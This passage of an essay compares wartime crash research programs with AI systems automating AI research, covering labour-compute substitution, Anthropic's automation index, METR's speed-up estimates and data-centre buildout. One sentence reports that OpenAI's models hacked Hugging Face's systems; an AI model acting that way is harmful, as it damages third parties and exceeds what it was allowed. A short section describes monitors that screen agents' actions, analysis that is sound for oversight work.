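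Fermentation began with tiny yields and companies that were reluctant to invest. A laboratory of the Department of Agriculture worked on getting more penicillin from the mould, while Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle worked on production. OSRD passed information between them and helped to obtain waivers so they could cooperate without breaking antitrust law. It also organised clinical tests, which eventually produced reports on over 10,000 patients. The War Production Board then recruited 20 companies to build up large-scale production. One patient needed about a million units, so the growth looked like this:

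| Date | Monthly output | Patients it could treat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | 40 million units | 40 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

Penicillin output doubled every two to three months on average, faster than spending or scientific staff grew at OSRD or the Rad Lab. The cost of a course of treatment fell from about $200 to under $10. Most of the growth in output came from building and improving factories that used a method already known to work. Chemical synthesis could not be expanded in the same way because the chemists never had a process worth putting in a factory.

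The synthetic program may even have slowed fermentation. A company that built a large fermentation plant risked losing its investment if the chemists succeeded a year later, and some accounts say that fear of that loss delayed construction. Funding a second approach can therefore delay the first.

Although the program failed, it was reasonable to try. In 1941 nobody knew whether mould could supply an army, and a cheap chemical process would have been enormously valuable. OSRD ended the work once fermentation had succeeded, so nobody knows how much longer the chemists would have needed. Still, the case is a reason not to judge a program by the quality of its researchers, since some of the country's best chemists and strongest drug companies worked on synthesis for much of the war and their work treated almost nobody.

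### Did mobilisation make factories more productive?

The enormous output of American war factories is often used as evidence that a crash effort makes an economy more efficient. The economist Alexander Field disagrees. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, defends his finding that productivity in American manufacturing fell. He uses total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with the labour and capital that went into it:

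TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that manufacturing TFP grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948, a total decline of about 9%. It fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, but Field relies mainly on the comparison between 1941 and 1948 because wartime prices and output are so hard to measure.

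Field's explanation is that factories suddenly had to make unfamiliar goods, with shortages that often interrupted production. They learned quickly, but much of what they learned applied to a single product. For example, a bomber plant might steadily reduce the cost of making B-24s, then switch to the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Its costs would start high and begin to fall again. Costs would be falling at almost any time, but productivity would have risen over the whole period only if a B-29 was worth enough B-24s to justify its price. After the war, the country stopped making most of these products, and much of the learning lost its value.

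Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II*, explains that another economist, Robert Gordon, has argued the opposite, that mobilisation laid the foundations for postwar growth. Part of the disagreement is about prices. The government later produced a price index for wartime defence goods that shows prices falling, which would make output and productivity look higher. Field replies that wartime statisticians lacked the data to measure munitions prices and assumed they were flat. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, because the United States had spent barely 5% of its 1940–45 defence total by December 1941.

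Field may also understate productivity growth by counting government-owned factories as capital in 1948, when some of them may have had little peacetime use. On his figures, these plants added 8% to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32% in 1948. Leaving them out of both years would raise TFP growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year, from −1.4% to roughly −0.5%, which is still far below the prewar rate.

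Field's case is strong for factories but weaker for research. OSRD cost very little compared with the production of ships, aircraft and ammunition, so even a large return on its work would hardly affect Field's productivity figures. In *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, Field (2008) does question the claim that military research produced large benefits for the wider economy, because productivity outside farming grew more slowly in 1941–48 than before or after. But the clusters that Gross and Sampat studied began to grow rapidly in the 1950s, too late to affect a comparison that ends in 1948. Both findings could be right, because mobilisation may have reduced productivity for several years while its research helped some industries to grow much later.

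### The economic return on Apollo

Kantor and Whalley asked whether NASA's spending had made the economy grow. NASA chose companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway, so they couldn't simply compare places that received contracts with places that didn't. Instead, they used declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies in the Soviet space program, and searched American patents from before 1958 for similar ones. This showed which industries in which counties already had relevant skills, without relying on NASA's choices. They then followed manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

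In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that companies receiving NASA money grew by about 35% to 50% in measures such as employment and output. Other industries in the same counties didn't benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The companies didn't become clearly more productive, and the effects were no greater in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Whalley said that a dollar of NASA spending added around 30 cents to output, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3.

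The multiplier is the least reliable of these results. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put it at 1.6, more than five times as high, so the estimate must be very sensitive to the method. The conclusion about productivity is more reliable, because the working paper also found no local technological spillovers. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025), the published version, describes the program's economic effects as modest.

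People who favour large public research programs argue that NASA's unusually good coordination and sense of purpose produced high returns. Apollo helped advance integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation, and Kantor and Whalley's data would leave out much of the value of these advances. They acknowledge that they don't measure benefits outside manufacturing or in other countries, or the results of research at universities and NASA's own centers. If a better computer chip made banks more efficient, for example, that gain wouldn't appear in their estimates. They regard their figures for technological spillovers as lower bounds.

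Kantor's explanation is that Apollo mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. NASA's planners likewise believed in 1961 that the landing needed no breakthrough. Apollo's reliance on existing ideas may also explain part of the contrast with OSRD, which pushed several young fields forward at once. But the two studies don't show that OSRD was a better investment, because Gross and Sampat mainly measured patents, while Kantor and Whalley looked for productivity gains. A place can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more efficient.

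Neither program existed to raise economic output. Whalley says Apollo's value should depend on how much people value sending someone to the Moon and back. Florida State University (2026) quotes Kantor, who works there, as saying the geopolitical benefits were real. A low multiplier is a good argument against starting a moonshot to stimulate the economy, but it is little help in judging whether NASA did its research quickly.

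### Programs chosen because the science was ready

All four programs are famous because they worked, which makes them a biased sample of crash programs. Suppose a government starts ten programs, of which three succeed in four years each and seven are still unfinished after twenty. If historians write only about the three successes, four years looks normal, although the average for all ten would be at least fifteen. The German and Japanese atomic projects failed despite a promising discovery and government support.

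The programs' speed also partly reflects the problems and companies their managers chose before the work began. OSRD favoured problems it expected to solve in time to help in the war, and NASA hired companies that already had the skills it needed. The same money might have achieved much less on a problem that nobody knew how to approach.

In 1971 President Nixon called for cancer research to get "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and reached the Moon. President Obama began a Cancer Moonshot in 2016, and President Biden renewed it in 2022. Doctors can now treat many cancers far better, but cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 researchers had no equivalent of a tested rocket engine or a known chain reaction to build on.

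OSRD's contract records reduce this bias because they include its failures as well as successes such as radar and the proximity fuze. A study of all 2,254 contracts is therefore better evidence about crash research than a history of the atomic bomb. But the records leave out the proposals that OSRD turned down, including any its experts rejected because the science wasn't ready.

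## What limits research when AI systems supply the labour

By 1944 OSRD had almost run out of scientists to recruit, and training new ones would have taken at least six years. AI could remove this limit, because once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies at once, and every copy starts with the same skills. But each copy needs computer chips to run on, and in AI research the experiments need those chips too.

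Copying an AI model relieves a shortage of researchers but increases demand for *compute*, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments on them. How much research then speeds up depends largely on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Most of the evidence comes from AI research itself, where companies use their own models to develop the next ones.

### Copies, chips and the tasks left to people

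In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. There were about 25 times as many agents as scientists and engineers at the Rad Lab's peak, but the comparison isn't fair, because an agent might spend a few minutes on one small job and a count of agents doesn't measure how many researchers they could replace.

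Running agents takes chips away from other uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so most of OpenAI's research compute probably still went to other uses for much of that time. Research agents also compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

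Running more copies of an AI model doesn't help with a task that the model can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains in efficiency, which let a model do more work on the same chips, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. A laboratory with a million agents writing code but only twenty people who could judge which experiments were worth running would soon have far more code than good experiments to run.

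### A formula for labour and compute

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula like this one:

R = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, both human and AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. R is the research effort they produce together. All three start at 1, so an R of 3 means three times the original effort. The number ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*:

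σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose AI gives a laboratory 30 times as much labour and its compute stays the same. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and

R = 1 / (0.5/30 + 0.5) ≈ 1.9

With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5, and

R = (0.5 × √30 + 0.5)² ≈ 10.5

The same 30-fold increase in labour therefore either fails to double research effort or raises it more than tenfold. The gap widens as labour grows:

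| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 266 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise output only up to a ceiling, just as fixed test times limit how much a schedule can be shortened. The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption, and changing them moves the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, giving compute a weight of 0.25 would raise it from 2 to 4. The duplication effect would reduce the gains further. If λ were 0.5, a 10.5-fold increase in effort would produce only 3.2 times the output.

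The formula also implies that a laboratory may do better by running fewer agents than it could. Suppose agents using 20% of its chips raise total labour 30-fold and leave 80% of the chips for experiments. With σ at 0.5, research effort rises 1.6-fold. A quarter as many agents, using 5% of the chips, would raise it 1.7-fold. With σ at 2, the laboratory would do better to run all the agents, which would raise effort about 10-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for a quarter of them.

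### Estimates from hiring and chip spending

Nobody has run an experiment that gives some research teams far more labour and others far more compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If σ is 2, for example, a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of compute should increase compute per employee by about 21%.

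The companies did buy a lot more computing, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58. Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a company can run fewer of them on its chips each time those models get bigger, even as computing gets cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

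The data are too weak to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. The data on research compute are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs at 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

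A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if it never changed, because the method uses only changes over time. If it did change, both estimates could be wrong. The risk is greater for the second, because holding the ratio fixed means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

How far AI could speed up its own development depends heavily on σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. If σ is above 1, this process could accelerate without new chips, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it could accelerate only if each improvement made later ones so much easier that a fixed group of human researchers would already have set off such an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider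 that fairly implausible.

### The argument over bottlenecks

Because there is so little direct evidence, much of the debate has relied on comparisons with other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes an Epoch AI argument based on American manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that a σ of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times its current speed. The estimates of σ he has heard for the wider economy imply limits from 2 to 100 times the current speed.

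Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide to research done by AI. The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could increase research labour a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or faster. He adds that σ tends to be higher over long periods, because companies reorganise production around whatever input has become plentiful. He expects that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

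Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

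That reply is weaker than it looks, because the largest models were also growing throughout those years. Cunningham and colleagues describe research by Gundlach and others showing that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute, multiplied by training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless compute also increases. Under the usual assumption that capability is the product of the two, it would rise to 10,000. Steady progress while compute was growing is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

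Davidson also finds the low speed limits implausible, since a huge supply of good researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. He guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between 0.83 and 1. In the table above, the results for the two ends of that range are close with 30 times the labour but differ threefold with 1,000 times. On his view, a shortage of compute would matter more late in an acceleration than at the start. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without new hardware.

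Epoch AI has since moved closer to this position. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "actually quite plausible" and says the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. The statement is cautious and gives no new value for σ.

### How much of the research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the most important levels in between, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person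 supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the prototype index from internal records such as Slack messages.

The 26% figure is the share of the work that Claude leads, not a measure of speed. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else got faster, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if nobody was waiting for the tasks it leads.

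Tests of particular skills have the same limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful, but the original researchers have already chosen the question and found a method that works. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

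*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### Whether research has become faster

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a long program can be worse than a short one. The company's own staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

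People aren't good at judging how AI tools affect their productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its reviewers' own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys on this. An influential 2025 experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made software developers less productive.

Speeding up workers also doesn't speed up overall AI progress by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies about fortyfold.

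The disagreement is about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In the formula with equal weights and fixed compute, σ is about 0.74 if doubling research effort takes five times the labour, and about 0.51 if it takes forty times. Both values are probably too low for research on algorithms, because part of overall AI progress comes from adding compute, which faster researchers don't speed up. Even so, Anthropic and one of its critics both seem to consider compute a serious constraint.

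Newer evidence has overtaken part of this argument. In November 2026 METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and says that METR credits AI with most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

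METR had access that no earlier outside study had described, including test scores for unreleased models. According to thezvi, adding those models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also makes it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate, which a reader could conclude from the public models alone.

METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the reasons for the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions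 to training new models on its own.

METR's result doesn't settle the argument about substitution, because compute wasn't fixed. If it had been, and if the twofold figure is right and AI caused most of the increase, a σ as low as 0.5 would be harder to defend, since at that value even unlimited labour could at most achieve a doubling. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a company that adds agents and chips together can speed up even if the two are strong complements.

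### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A one-time doubling in speed would be large, but much less consequential than an acceleration that kept going. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. In their model this happens when

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

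For the first term, they use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. This gives a value of about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

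One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

A fourfold gain over 16 points is below the threshold, which would require more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2 times would mean a gain of only 2% to 4% per point.

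The margin is less secure than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues include in their evidence an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the fourfold figure would pass. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they believe recent gains per point have been larger. The calculation, which they call very rough, can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

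An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose two parts of a program each use half of its compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The program now needs about half as much compute, and further work on that part can save little more. The gains resume only when AI can also improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where a computer can quickly check whether a change has helped. Improvements that need better data or a new approach to learning could take longer.

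### Human review and pauses

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder report that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who spent one hour a day checking other people's code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to check eight times as much with the same care.

Automated review can relieve this, and Anthropic already relies on it to watch for dangerous behaviour. Mint reports that a monitor screens every action Anthropic's agents take, usually within seconds. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated checks, and people see about 50 of them. If people spent ten minutes on every flagged transcript, the company would need more than 400 full-time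 reviewers.

These checks are for catching harmful actions, but an experiment can be harmless and still be bad, so someone also has to decide whether the results are right and what to try next. The time people spend on this is partly a choice, unlike the flight time of a test shell. A company can speed up by reviewing less, but it then risks building on mistakes nobody has noticed.

Accidents can stop work. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). A partial pause in training leaves researchers free to work on other things, just as NASA kept testing uncrewed rockets after the Apollo fire.

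A laboratory that works at twice its old speed loses two months of progress, measured at the old pace, for every month it pauses. Its managers therefore have more reason to avoid pausing just when agents are doing more work that people haven't checked. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Local politics can also slow research by limiting compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

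### Sciences that depend on physical tests

AI research is unusually well suited to AI labour because its experiments run on computers. Whitfill and Wu give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. A computer could run each candidate solution and measure the result, so nobody had to build anything physical. Most of the problems that OSRD and NASA worked on couldn't be tested on computers alone.

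Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how long particular technologies would take to develop even with very capable AI. It suggests choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and then estimating the time. The only public example it knows of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. So physical work isn't always slow, but this estimate assumes robots that can do the building.

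The wartime programs can help show what would limit research done with AI labour, because we know what delayed them. AI could have drawn the blueprints for the Y-12 uranium plant faster, and it might have designed the Hanford reactors sooner. But builders would still have had to stack the graphite, and Los Alamos would still have had to wait for plutonium from a reactor.

AI could save more time by making some tests unnecessary. If an AI system had correctly ruled out nine-tenths of the 14,000 compounds that OSRD's malaria program tried in animals, researchers would have had only about 1,400 to test. They would still have had to give the promising drugs to people with malaria and wait to see whether the patients recovered.

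## How large a crash AI program could be, and whether history sets an upper bound

A government that wanted AI to do much of its research would first need chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them. In July 2025 Berg and Ho, who calculated the Manhattan Project's and NASA's peak shares of GDP, estimated how much computing a program of that size could buy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

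### Epoch AI's estimate

In Berg and Ho's scenario, the US government starts the project, companies pool their chips, and yearly investment reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA at its peak. They assume money and political support are plentiful, so the estimate covers only physical limits. They neither recommend nor predict such a project.

The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year at today's GDP, and NASA's 0.8% would be about $244 billion. Adjusting only for inflation would give much less, since the whole Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Share of GDP is the better measure here because it reflects how much of its economy a country was willing to commit.

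To turn the larger sum into computing, Berg and Ho assume $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. They start from Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they assume that this improves by 30% a year. The project then trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed. The total is

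0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho also extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American companies and suppose that the project takes over nearly all the chips. That gives it the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The operation count may be somewhat high. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at ordinary precision, so 27 million would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ under the assumptions of the first calculation. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, is close to that.

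A run of that size would be about 500 times larger than any before July 2025. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace they would reach that size in four and a half years, in about 2029. The project would be roughly two years ahead of that trend. Berg and Ho think pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year, because it would multiply the largest project's computing by four or five. About half of the gain would therefore come from reallocation, as it did when the Rad Lab hired physicists from universities.

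They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as the Army did with AAA ratings. But the 7.4 GW estimate looks low. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's 15 million H100 equivalents then used over 10 GW. At that rate, the project's 27 million would need about 18 GW. Newer chips are more efficient, but the project's chips would have to be 2.4 times as efficient as that stock to need only 7.4 GW.

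Berg and Ho also have doubts, because engineers usually test a training method at intermediate sizes before risking it on the largest run, and these tests take time. If engineers required a run at each tenfold step and each run took 100 days, reaching a model 500 times larger would take three runs, or 300 days, not counting time to study the results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

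A war could also provide the political will for the project while cutting off its supply of chips, especially a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Buying so many chips could also raise their price, just as government research money can raise scientists' pay, and the estimate leaves this out.

### Private spending has passed both shares

Companies have since spent a far larger share of GDP than either historical program. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, 2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the companies' guidance at $720–740 billion at the end of October. That is about 2.4% of the GDP figure Berg and Ho used, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times NASA's.

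Some of this money is spent abroad or has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending. But even if only a third of the four companies' spending were for AI in the United States, it would match NASA's peak share, and a sixth would match the Manhattan Project's.

The companies' spending is doubling about every 14 months. NASA's budget doubled every 18 months in the early 1960s, and the Manhattan Project's doubled every 3.3 months in 1943–44. But the Manhattan Project's spending started from $2 million a month, while the companies' started from more than $30 billion a month.

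So a program with $244 billion a year would now be smaller than the private effort. If the government bought chips the companies would have bought anyway, the national total would barely change. The government could add more by continuing to pay if investors lost patience. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the companies lost $900 billion of market value in a day after announcing their results, and that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion.

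For now, investors haven't stopped the growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to spend $278 billion that year. If that second-hand figure is right, SpaceX alone will exceed NASA's peak share.

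However, spending more money doesn't immediately provide more computing. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its earlier budget to the rising cost of memory chips.

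### How long the buildings take

A crash program could order everything on its first day and still wait years for some of it. Epoch AI, which tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Berg and Ho cite an Epoch report that power plants above 3 GW have historically taken about five years.

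neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a reposted article of unclear origin, gives about five years for a typical solar, wind or battery project, including permits and grid studies, and about a decade for a transmission line. It also puts the backlog for gas turbines into the early 2030s. If so, Berg and Ho's plan to rely on gas would work only for plants that already had turbines on order.

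Chip factories are also slow to build. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The memory company Micron broke ground on a new plant in Idaho in 2022 and later forecast its first output for 2027.

| Facility | Approximate time to build |
| --- | --- |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
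| Advanced chip factory (TSMC, Arizona) | 3.5 years |
| Memory factory (Micron, Idaho) | 5 years |
| Power plant above 3 GW | 5 years |
| Solar, wind or battery project | 5 years |
| Transmission line | 10 years |

A three-year program could therefore build data centres, but most of its chips would have to come from factories that already existed or were well under way. It would have to take chips and power from other users, much as the wartime programs took scientists from other work.

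A crash program would have many chips to take. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that much of it isn't used by the leading AI companies. If the stock kept tripling each year, it passed Berg and Ho's 27 million H100 equivalents around the middle of 2026, though their chips were all in the United States.

Putting the equivalent of 27 million H100s in one place would be much harder. The largest single data centre had the equivalent of 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. A run on 27 million would therefore have to be spread over many sites. The United States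 also hasn't pooled its companies' chips, so the 2027 date now looks very unlikely.

Electricity takes a long time to secure but costs little compared with the data centres it powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a data centre at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $222 billion for 7.4 GW. Berg and Ho estimate that the gas plants would cost about $8 billion. A program could pay three times the normal price for its power plants and raise its total cost by only about 7%. But paying more mostly moves a buyer up the queue for turbines and doesn't make factories produce more of them quickly. AAA ratings had the same problem in 1944.

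Smaller countries would reach the limits of their power supply much earlier. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

### What governments have launched

The American government's main program, the Genesis Mission, is far smaller than the government's description of it suggests. President Trump signed an order creating it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, under the Department of Energy. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared it to Apollo.

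A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had committed $2.5 billion, much of it as computing and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if they spent all of it in one year, it would be a much smaller share of GDP than OSRD's:

| Program | Equivalent yearly spending today | Share of GDP |
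| --- | --- | --- |
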